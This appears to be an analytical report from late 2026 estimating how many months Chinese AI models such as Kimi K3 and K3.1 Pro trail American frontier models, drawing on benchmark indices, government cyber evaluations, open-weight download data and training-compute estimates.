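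When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points on the version of the index then in use. Only Anthropic's Fable 5, at 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 59, scored higher. K3 also entered Arena's web development leaderboard in first place. On that leaderboard, developers choose between two models' attempts at the same task. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives K3's preliminary rating as 1,679 and reports that it came first in six of the seven areas.

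Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". It cited K3's win in web development and its rank above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, at a 40% lower price. Earlier, on launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability.

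Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, made a similar claim in his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports his view that K3 had cut the gap, usually estimated at six to eight months, to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

Describing the lag as "weeks" has a sound basis. K3 came out about seven weeks after Opus 4.8, the first American model to score at K3's level on the Artificial Analysis index. But the lag on the ECI was four to five months. Axios relied on still narrower evidence, a win in web development, which is only one kind of coding.

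K3's price advantage also depended on which model it was compared with. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task on its index, about half as much as Opus 4.8 at $1.80. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher than K3, cost $1.04.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, replied that K3 was at least four months behind, with six months as the median guess. He saw a familiar pattern in the coverage, in which a Chinese lab releases a model, someone cites one impressive benchmark, and commentators conclude that the American lead has disappeared. He thought K3's scores overstated its ability, partly because Moonshot ran all its tests at the highest effort setting, at which K3 typically used many more tokens than Fable or Sol did in similar tests. Benchmarks also tend to favour short, well-defined tasks over long ones. K3 still seemed clearly weaker to him than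 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, so he reasoned that the gap had to be more than three months.

That last argument is the most persuasive, because it needs no estimate of how much the benchmarks overstate K3's ability. However, it compares K3 with a model that only selected organisations could use, whereas Axios and Fedasiuk were mainly comparing it with models on general sale. Two other judgements that thezvi quotes support the same conclusion. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had joined OpenAI, found K3 about level with the best public models of early 2026 at coding as an agent. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was about eight months behind. Both were informal impressions from the first few days, and Ball worked for a competitor.

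Nathan Lambert was more impressed, calling K3 a "true frontier model" in Interconnects. He ranked Moonshot third among the world's labs, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google DeepMind seventh. He also argued that, after K3, people should think it more likely that China could take an outright lead, though he still estimated the gap at three to five months.

A Chinese company can be ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division while China is behind the United States, because the comparison between countries counts only the best lab in each. Much of the argument in July was between people who focused on how many American companies K3 had passed and people who focused on the two it had not.

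K3's position on the index soon weakened, partly because the tests changed. In September, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, on which the best models all scored near the top, and added harder tests. Fable 5 fell from 60 to 50 on version 4.3, and K3 fell from 57 to 44 on the slightly later version 4.3.2, so the gap between them grew from 3 points to about 6. Newer American models scored higher still, with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both at 53.

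### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the new index

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. It went on sale on 23 October 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page listed it at 55 points, fourth of 215 models. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that it scored above Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. He named only Opus 5.5, at 58, as ahead of it, so the fourth place on Artificial Analysis' page is slightly less favourable. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had previously scored so high relative to the leading models.

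Its lead over GPT-6 Astra lasted four days. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with version 5, and the rankings changed although no new American model had come out.

| Model | Version 4.3.2, 23 October | Version 5, 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

Artificial Analysis had planned version 5 of its index well before K3.1 Pro existed as a product. In September, it wrote that it had been working on version 5 for months and was adding private tests to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 is the first in which private tests make up most of the index.

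The 12-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 may partly reflect training aimed at public tests, which would help K3.1 Pro less on the private ones. But the subject matter of the index also changed. Terminal-Bench-Science, a new public test, counts for 15%. On this test, Moonshot reports 38.1% for K3.1 Pro, 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. If Artificial Analysis got similar results, the test alone accounts for nearly 4 of the 12 points. The new version also dropped GDPval-AA, a public test of office work on which K3.1 Pro had been almost level with Opus 5.5.

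Scores on individual tests suggest that Moonshot improved some skills much more than others. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares K3.1 Pro with K3 using Artificial Analysis's results. K3.1 Pro's score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 58% to 73% on automating business software. It rose only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and from 23% to 25% on CritPt's physics problems. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, which seems to have focused mostly on agent tasks. This makes the model more useful for such tasks, but it also means that an index weighted towards them rose faster than the model's general ability.

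As far as outsiders can check, Moonshot did not inflate the scores it published. It reported 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly below the 67% measured independently, and included the poor science result. But accurate scores can still mislead, because the developer chooses the tests. Moonshot's comparison showed K3.1 Pro ahead of both American models on long coding projects, complex agent tasks and financial documents. Franzen points out that the comparison also mixed Moonshot's own tests with scores from elsewhere that were obtained with different agent software and under different conditions.

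Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index to compare models over time without the breaks between versions. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate based on item response theory, the method that CAISI and Epoch AI use. Raschka lists K3.1 Pro at 337 points on this scale, level with Fable 5.1. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights, or 52 days counting from 23 October, when customers could first use the model. K3 had been 95 days behind when its weights came out, so Moonshot had cut its lag by about a month between the two releases.

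American labs then moved ahead again. Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index, and OpenAI took second place on the Intelligence Index with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's backward-looking lag had grown to about three months.

### Public and private tests

If developers train on public tests, or on tasks much like them, public leaderboards will understate the lag. To estimate by how much, a study from before the release of Kimi K3 compared open-weight and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The results for Chinese open models alone were almost the same back to July 2024.

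On most benchmarks, the researchers set a threshold at every 5 percentage points. They measured the time from when the first closed model crossed each threshold to when the first open model did. This gave about 110 data points, each dated to the open model's release.

Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so the researchers had to decide which threshold crossings to trust. They rejected a threshold if some untested model would probably have crossed it first and changed the gap significantly. If the same pair of models appeared at several thresholds on one benchmark, they counted the pair once. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first judgement in each case. The researchers overruled it several times, always to accept a data point it had rejected.

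The measured gap between open and closed models can be longer than the lag of any one model. On the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, Kimi K2.5 was the first open model to cross a threshold that a closed model had crossed about ten months earlier. That data point counted as a ten-month gap, although K2.5 as a whole was closer to the frontier. A model that makes a big jump will often cross several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before.

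The gap was smallest on both kinds of test around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and then grew. The two sets of benchmarks share no tests, so their agreement makes the trend more credible.

Several things could make the private gap look too large:

- Testers who want to keep their tasks secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and some of these serve the models with subtle faults.
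- The first model to cross a threshold is often one that had a lucky run, and benchmarks usually test more closed models, which gives the closed side more chances to be lucky.
- OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and companies whose models took the ARC tests over the internet could have seen the tasks. Both would have helped closed models.

Other biases make the gap look too small. Developers can train on the general type of task even when they cannot see the questions, so keeping tests private only partly protects them. The researchers suspected that the gap was larger in real work, because the big closed labs have more business customers to learn from and focus less on benchmarks. Some of the public scores, especially the older ones, also came from developers, including about 70% of those on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

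The study's private tests also cover different subjects from its public ones. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, which had the largest gap, were private. Chinese models might do badly on them because the questions are secret or because the models are weaker at that kind of reasoning, and 17 benchmarks are too few to tell which. A cleaner experiment would give the same models old public questions and new private ones of the same type and difficulty.

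The study helps explain a disagreement over DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months, while CAISI found a lag of about eight. In the study's results, the lag on public tests is close to DeepSeek's figure, and the lag on private tests is close to CAISI's. The match is imperfect, because the hacking puzzles on which V4 did worst in CAISI's evaluation are public. But a developer that judges itself mainly by well-known public tests could honestly underestimate its lag by several months.

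Changes in which tests people use have a similar effect over time, because Chinese models eventually catch up on any old set of tests. SemiAnalysis scored models on the benchmarks of each era, scaling the best result on each benchmark to 100. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up on the tests of 2022 to 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but reasoning models had already opened a new gap on harder problems.

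### Open-weight models, where China leads

Among models that anyone can download, Chinese labs are clearly ahead. Lambert and Brand tracked the best open model from each region on Arena and the Artificial Analysis index, assigning each model to the country where its developer is headquartered. China passed the United States on Arena in December 2024 with DeepSeek V3, and its lead had grown by January 2026.

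The best Chinese open model still led its American counterparts at the end of 2026, though Amazon had released a serious competitor, Ergo, with open weights on 1 December. Raschka gives Ergo 323 points on the Progress Index, about the level of Fable 5, a closed model that was 175 days old at the time. K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, has 337 points, which matches a closed model released almost three months after Fable 5. By this measure, the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

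Europe is further behind. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26 points on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, compared with 46 for K3.1 Pro. Large 4 does best in knowledge work, at about 41 out of 100, and worst in science, at 13.

How far open-weight models trail the best closed models depends heavily on whether K3.1 Pro is counted among them. When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index came out, Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best downloadable models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported that both scored 32. That was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and 4 behind Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Moonshot released the weights a week later, which cut the open-weight gap to 12 points. On the coding test FrontierCode, however, DeepSeek's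 model scored 28%, ahead of K3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, which both scored just under 26%.

China's lead in use is larger than its lead in performance. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The Chinese total had grown almost twelvefold in a year, and the American total about fourfold.

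Developers are also building on Chinese models more often. The share of new adaptations on Hugging Face that started from a Chinese model rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from under 3% to over 70% in 14 months. The OpenRouter data cover only the ten most popular open models each month, so they miss companies whose use is spread over many smaller models.

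Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can create a large lead in use, because people who want an open model tend to pick the best one. That probably explains part of the pattern, but Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. Without it, China would have about 208 million, well below the American total.

Many Qwen downloads are of small models that are far from the frontier. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as the entire ranges of six other developers, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads in the survey, while K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Automated software can also fetch the same small model repeatedly, and each request counts as a download. A company that downloads a large model once and serves it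 to thousands of staff adds only one download to the total.

Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of similar size. Among large general-purpose models, two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had roughly 17 to 20 times their target downloads. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 were well below theirs.

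## Gaps in single fields and in unreleased models

The gap can vary widely between subjects, and a general index averages over them. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came within 3 points of the leader on Artificial Analysis's index but scored less than half as much as the leading American models on a test of writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to attack it. The lag also depends on whether it is measured from a model's release or from its first use inside the lab, because American labs have used some of their best models for months before customers could.

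### Cybersecurity

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3 a week after Moonshot announced the model. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model earns partial credit for each stage it reaches toward a working attack. K3 scored 32% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models are unnamed, which makes their average hard to date.

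K3 never reached the last stage, which gives an attacker control of the target. On average, the American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since a model that succeeded 9% of the time would have only about a 2% chance of failing on all 41.

The institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. One success in ten is weak evidence about K3's reliability, because its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%.

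These results were preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the institutes to a few tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, as in CAISI's July comparison with GLM-5.2.

A gap of 44 percentage points need not mean a long lag. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the best model that Britain's institute had tested by March 2026, averaged 15.6 steps on a 32-step network attack when given extended time, according to the wiki page *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. If K3 was tested on the same simulation with a similar time allowance, it did slightly better than a model about five months older. American scores jumped in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and much of the gap may therefore have opened in the three months before K3 came out.

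Before UK AISI tested K3, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Both of the recent models tested were Chinese. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

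Both did worse on the simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and had never been at the frontier in hacking. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark took this as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with these labs. The institute was more cautious, because it had only a few simulated networks and could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track during a long task.

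Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag with a cybersecurity-only version of its capability index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leaders, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

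The British and American estimates are closer than they look because they measure the lag up to different dates. UK AISI measured up to the Chinese model's release, while Epoch AI measured up to mid-October. GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when SemiAnalysis was already discussing it. Measured up to that date, its lag was between four and five and a half months, which is within the British range.

The July estimate left open whether Chinese labs could repeat the jump that American models had made in April. By December they had repeated at least part of it. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's October model with one that Anthropic had launched in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

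| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (attacker starts inside) | Completed 3 of 10 attempts, average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10 attempts, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced (attacker starts outside) | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Completed none, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy (no planted route in) | Completed none of 12 attempts | Completed none of 12 attempts |

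There were too few attempts to show which model is better, but the results make a large difference unlikely. Both models used the same agent software. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off. K3.1 Pro ran as sold and refused none of the tasks, although Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data. The lag was about four and a half months, in line with the July estimate.

A week earlier, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had already reported that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

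The December test did not cover exploit writing, where K3 had been weakest in July. The Decoder suggested that this weakness might come from distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. If Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers, few of them would have been about advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. The later results on simulated networks neither confirm nor refute this explanation. Other Chinese models can write some exploits. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 used public security fixes that had not yet reached users to write working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser.

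### Contest and research mathematics

AFP reported in July 2026 that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social network Xiaohongshu, had scored 100% on that year's six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to NDTV. Chinese systems therefore have no measurable lag on this contest, but a perfect score doesn't show whether a system barely solved the hardest problem or could have solved much harder ones.

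Research mathematics has no such ceiling, and American labs produced its best-known AI results of 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about points in a plane. In October, OpenAI published proofs of the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. The same month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams used a proof from an internal Anthropic model to refute two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. In December, Google DeepMind's agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory.

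None of these results came from a Chinese system, which suggests a larger gap in research than in contests. But a list of famous proofs is a rough measure, because labs choose which problems to work on and which successes to announce, and a company with far more computing power can try many more problems. At least three of the five results came from models that the public could not use, so they are weak evidence about the gap between released models.

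Epoch AI's FrontierMath allows a fairer comparison because every model is tested on the same very hard problems. In July, K3 had not yet matched the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro, so it lagged by more than seven months in this kind of mathematics, compared with four to five months on Epoch AI's general index. However, OpenAI's access to part of FrontierMath may have helped GPT-5.2 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro's small gain on CritPt's physics problems also suggests that the lag is longer in some fields than on the general index.

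Contest mathematics is probably easier for a lab that is behind to master than research mathematics. Thousands of old contest problems have known solutions, so a lab can give a model plenty of practice and check its answers. Research problems have no known solution to check against, and the statement to be proved may be false.

### Paid work

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, launched a benchmark in November 2026 with 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and Patel write in *GDPx* (2026) that they chose fields where they expect the most capable models to earn the most money, and left out government, real estate and insurance.

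The tasks are very hard. In early November, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard with 12.0%. The highest-scoring Chinese model listed was DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, with 5.4%, while GLM-5.3 scored 2.7%. DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead of OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna, at 5.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7, at 3.9%. If all tasks counted equally, Opus 5.5 would have solved about 25 of them, DeepSeek's model 11 and GLM-5.3 five or six.

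New models widened the gap within weeks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top four places, and two Google models came fifth and sixth with 10.9% and 10.1%. No Chinese model therefore scored above 10.1%, just over half the leader's score.

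The American scores would have been higher still without safety filters, which sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those three fields and argue that either ranking could be correct. The ranking with all 11 fields shows how much work a customer can get done, while the second is closer to what the models can do. Law and finance added almost nothing to the comparison at launch because nearly every model scored zero in both.

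A benchmark built from tasks that even the leading models usually fail is a poor measure of how well a model does ordinary work. In August, SemiAnalysis judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 "genuinely capable of many of the same coding and agentic tasks" that had built Anthropic's business. GLM-5.3 then scored under 3% on GDPx. Both findings can be right, since most paying customers don't need a model to design chips. The Chinese models could be good enough for nearly everything a company does and still be far behind what a laboratory working at the limit of AI needs.

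Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, under the same conditions for each model. In the October round, six models got 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, analysing data and drafting short research reports. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place. They did best on well-defined tasks and fell short on those that needed broader judgement, such as designing an experiment. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models, a group that Chinese labs lead, struggled even on the well-defined tasks. Eleven tasks from one employer are too few to measure the size of the gap. But they are the kind of work people might pay for, and the results do not support the idea that the gap is a matter of weeks.

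### Coding, video and spatial reasoning

Chinese models have most clearly competed for first place in coding. James (2026) reported in Tom's Hardware that K3 led in front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. A model that produces attractive layouts and typography can win votes there without being better at other programming.

K3.1 Pro also did well on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where strict automatic tests check a model's work at a command line. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On that evidence, Moonshot was ahead of OpenAI and level with Anthropic in October. The lead over OpenAI is specific to this kind of task, since GPT-6 Astra was 30 points ahead on the science version of the benchmark.

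China is also strong in video, thanks to ByteDance's Seedance. Estimates of its lag don't reflect this strength because the general indices test language models.

Spatial reasoning shows the opposite pattern. Epoch AI tested models on photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

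The table sets the lags for single fields beside two general estimates. All are for open-weight models, and every model it names is Chinese.

| Field | Model | Lag in months | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI's index | Best open-weight models | 4 on average | Each day, January to May 2026 |
| General capability, Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 3 December 2026 |
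| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | Its release |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | Its release |
| Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 | Its release |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.5 | Its release |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | October 2026 |
| Spatial reasoning | Open-weight models | About 7 | September 2026 |

Most of the lags in single fields are longer than the general ones, perhaps partly because Chinese labs concentrate on the popular tests that feed into general indices. But testers' choice of fields could produce the same pattern. Governments study hacking because American models have recently made large advances in it, and a follower usually looks furthest behind just after such an advance. Nobody has measured lags across a representative set of fields.

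### Models that only staff can use

Almost all of these lags are measured from the day an American lab released or announced a model, but the lab's employees usually had it earlier. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model and gave selected organisations access on 7 April. It released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, at least 105 days after its staff first had Mythos Preview.

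UK AISI's December test shows roughly when a Chinese model caught up with that class in one field. It found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day as Fable 5. Suppose that Mythos Preview was already about as good at hacking in February. The lag then depends on which American and which Chinese date an analyst picks:

| Starting point | Until K3.1 Pro went on sale (23 October) | Until its weights were public (4 November) |
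|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff had the model (24 February) | 241 days, 7.9 months | 253 days, 8.3 months |
| Selected organisations had access (7 April) | 199 days, 6.5 months | 211 days, 6.9 months |
| A public model was on sale (9 June) | 136 days, 4.5 months | 148 days, 4.9 months |

The lag is four and a half months or more than eight months, depending on which dates are used. The figures in the first two rows would be too high if Mythos Preview was weaker than Mythos 5, because an earlier Chinese model might already have matched it. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model in mid-October was still 5 points below Mythos Preview, which is some reason to doubt that an earlier Chinese model had matched it.

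The right starting date depends on the purpose of the comparison. A business choosing between products can ignore February, because it could not have bought the model then. A government that wants to know which country's labs reached a capability first should count from February.

Mythos Preview was unusual in that 63 days passed between its release to selected organisations and the public release of a model of its class. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and released it publicly 13 days later. When the delay is that short, it makes little difference which of the two dates is used.

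A fair comparison of internal models has to treat both countries alike. If a lab's holding time is the period between having a model and releasing it, then

internal lag = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time.

With a public lag of 136 days and an American holding time of 105 days, the internal lag would be 241 days if Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready. If Moonshot had held it for a month, the internal lag would be about 211 days. The internal lag equals the public lag only if the two countries' holding times are equal.

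Far less is known about what Chinese labs hold back, but release dates give a rough upper limit on how long Moonshot AI held K3.1 Pro. Moonshot describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a lab teaches a finished base model particular skills. K3.1 Pro went on sale 99 days after Moonshot announced K3. If the extra training began after the announcement, Moonshot held the finished model for less than 99 days, and probably much less, because the training took time. A lab that is behind also has less reason to wait, since a model that would attract customers today may look ordinary after the next American release. But that is an argument from incentives, and a Chinese company could have a much stronger model that outsiders have never seen.

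There is better evidence about American labs. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely. Employees have little basis for comparing their models with unreleased Chinese ones, and talk of a secret, powerful model can help a company's reputation. The mathematical results are stronger evidence. An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

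Staff at the two companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Axios. If the companies did that, Chinese models could catch up on every public leaderboard while the gap in internal models stayed the same or grew.

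## Computing power, distillation and efficiency as explanations

Chinese labs are months behind in capability but much further behind in computing power. American officials mostly attribute the small capability gap to distillation from American models. Chinese officials credit their country's research, and many analysts point to efficient engineering. Chinese labs may also have had more chips than US export controls were meant to allow.

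### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI publishes estimates and grades its confidence in each.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 125.8 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 (update) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Confident | 136.5 |
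| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 145.1 |

OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 Thinking, and xAI used about 120 times as much for Grok 4. Yet K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored only 5 points lower, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the American frontier. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but even if it were three times too high, OpenAI would still have used about five times as much compute as Moonshot.

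More compute did not reliably produce a better model. Grok 4 used over seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. Among non-reasoning models, Grok 3 used about a hundred times as much as DeepSeek's V3 update and scored two points higher. Methods also improve quickly. K2 Thinking, released two and a half years after GPT-4, used a fifth as much compute and scored 19 points higher.

Part of the saving comes from a design known as mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the model. A common rule of thumb is

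training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, but only 22 billion are active for any token. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which, with 22 billion active parameters, implies about 36 trillion training tokens. If all 235 billion parameters had been active, training on the same number of tokens would have taken nearly eleven times as much compute.

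Epoch AI's table ends before Kimi K3. The formula requires the number of active parameters and the amount of training text, so K3's headline size of 2.8 trillion parameters isn't enough to apply it.

### Shares of the world's computing power

In May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, using Epoch AI's data on who owns the chips, and assumes it will reach about 15% by 2031.

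The 15% is a share of computing performance by location, while the 11% is a share of electrical power by owner. Measuring by power somewhat overstates China's share of computing, because Huawei's systems use more electricity for the same work. Neither figure counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad toward China's share.

World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If capacity in both China and the United States has grown at that rate, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power has what the leader had about 16 months earlier. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, so Chinese labs have got more capability from their chips than their share of the world's hardware would suggest.

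American companies are also spending far more. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. That averages about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and $160 billion for each American company.

### Export controls and rented chips

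The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, made by the Dutch company ASML. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, and tightened the rules over the next two years. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that complied with the rules. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on one of these, the H800, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

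Chinese companies could also rent better chips in other countries. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that the White House had accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, K3 is poor evidence of how much a lab can do without advanced chips.

The Commerce Department tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of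 computing power. Data centres already above that limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

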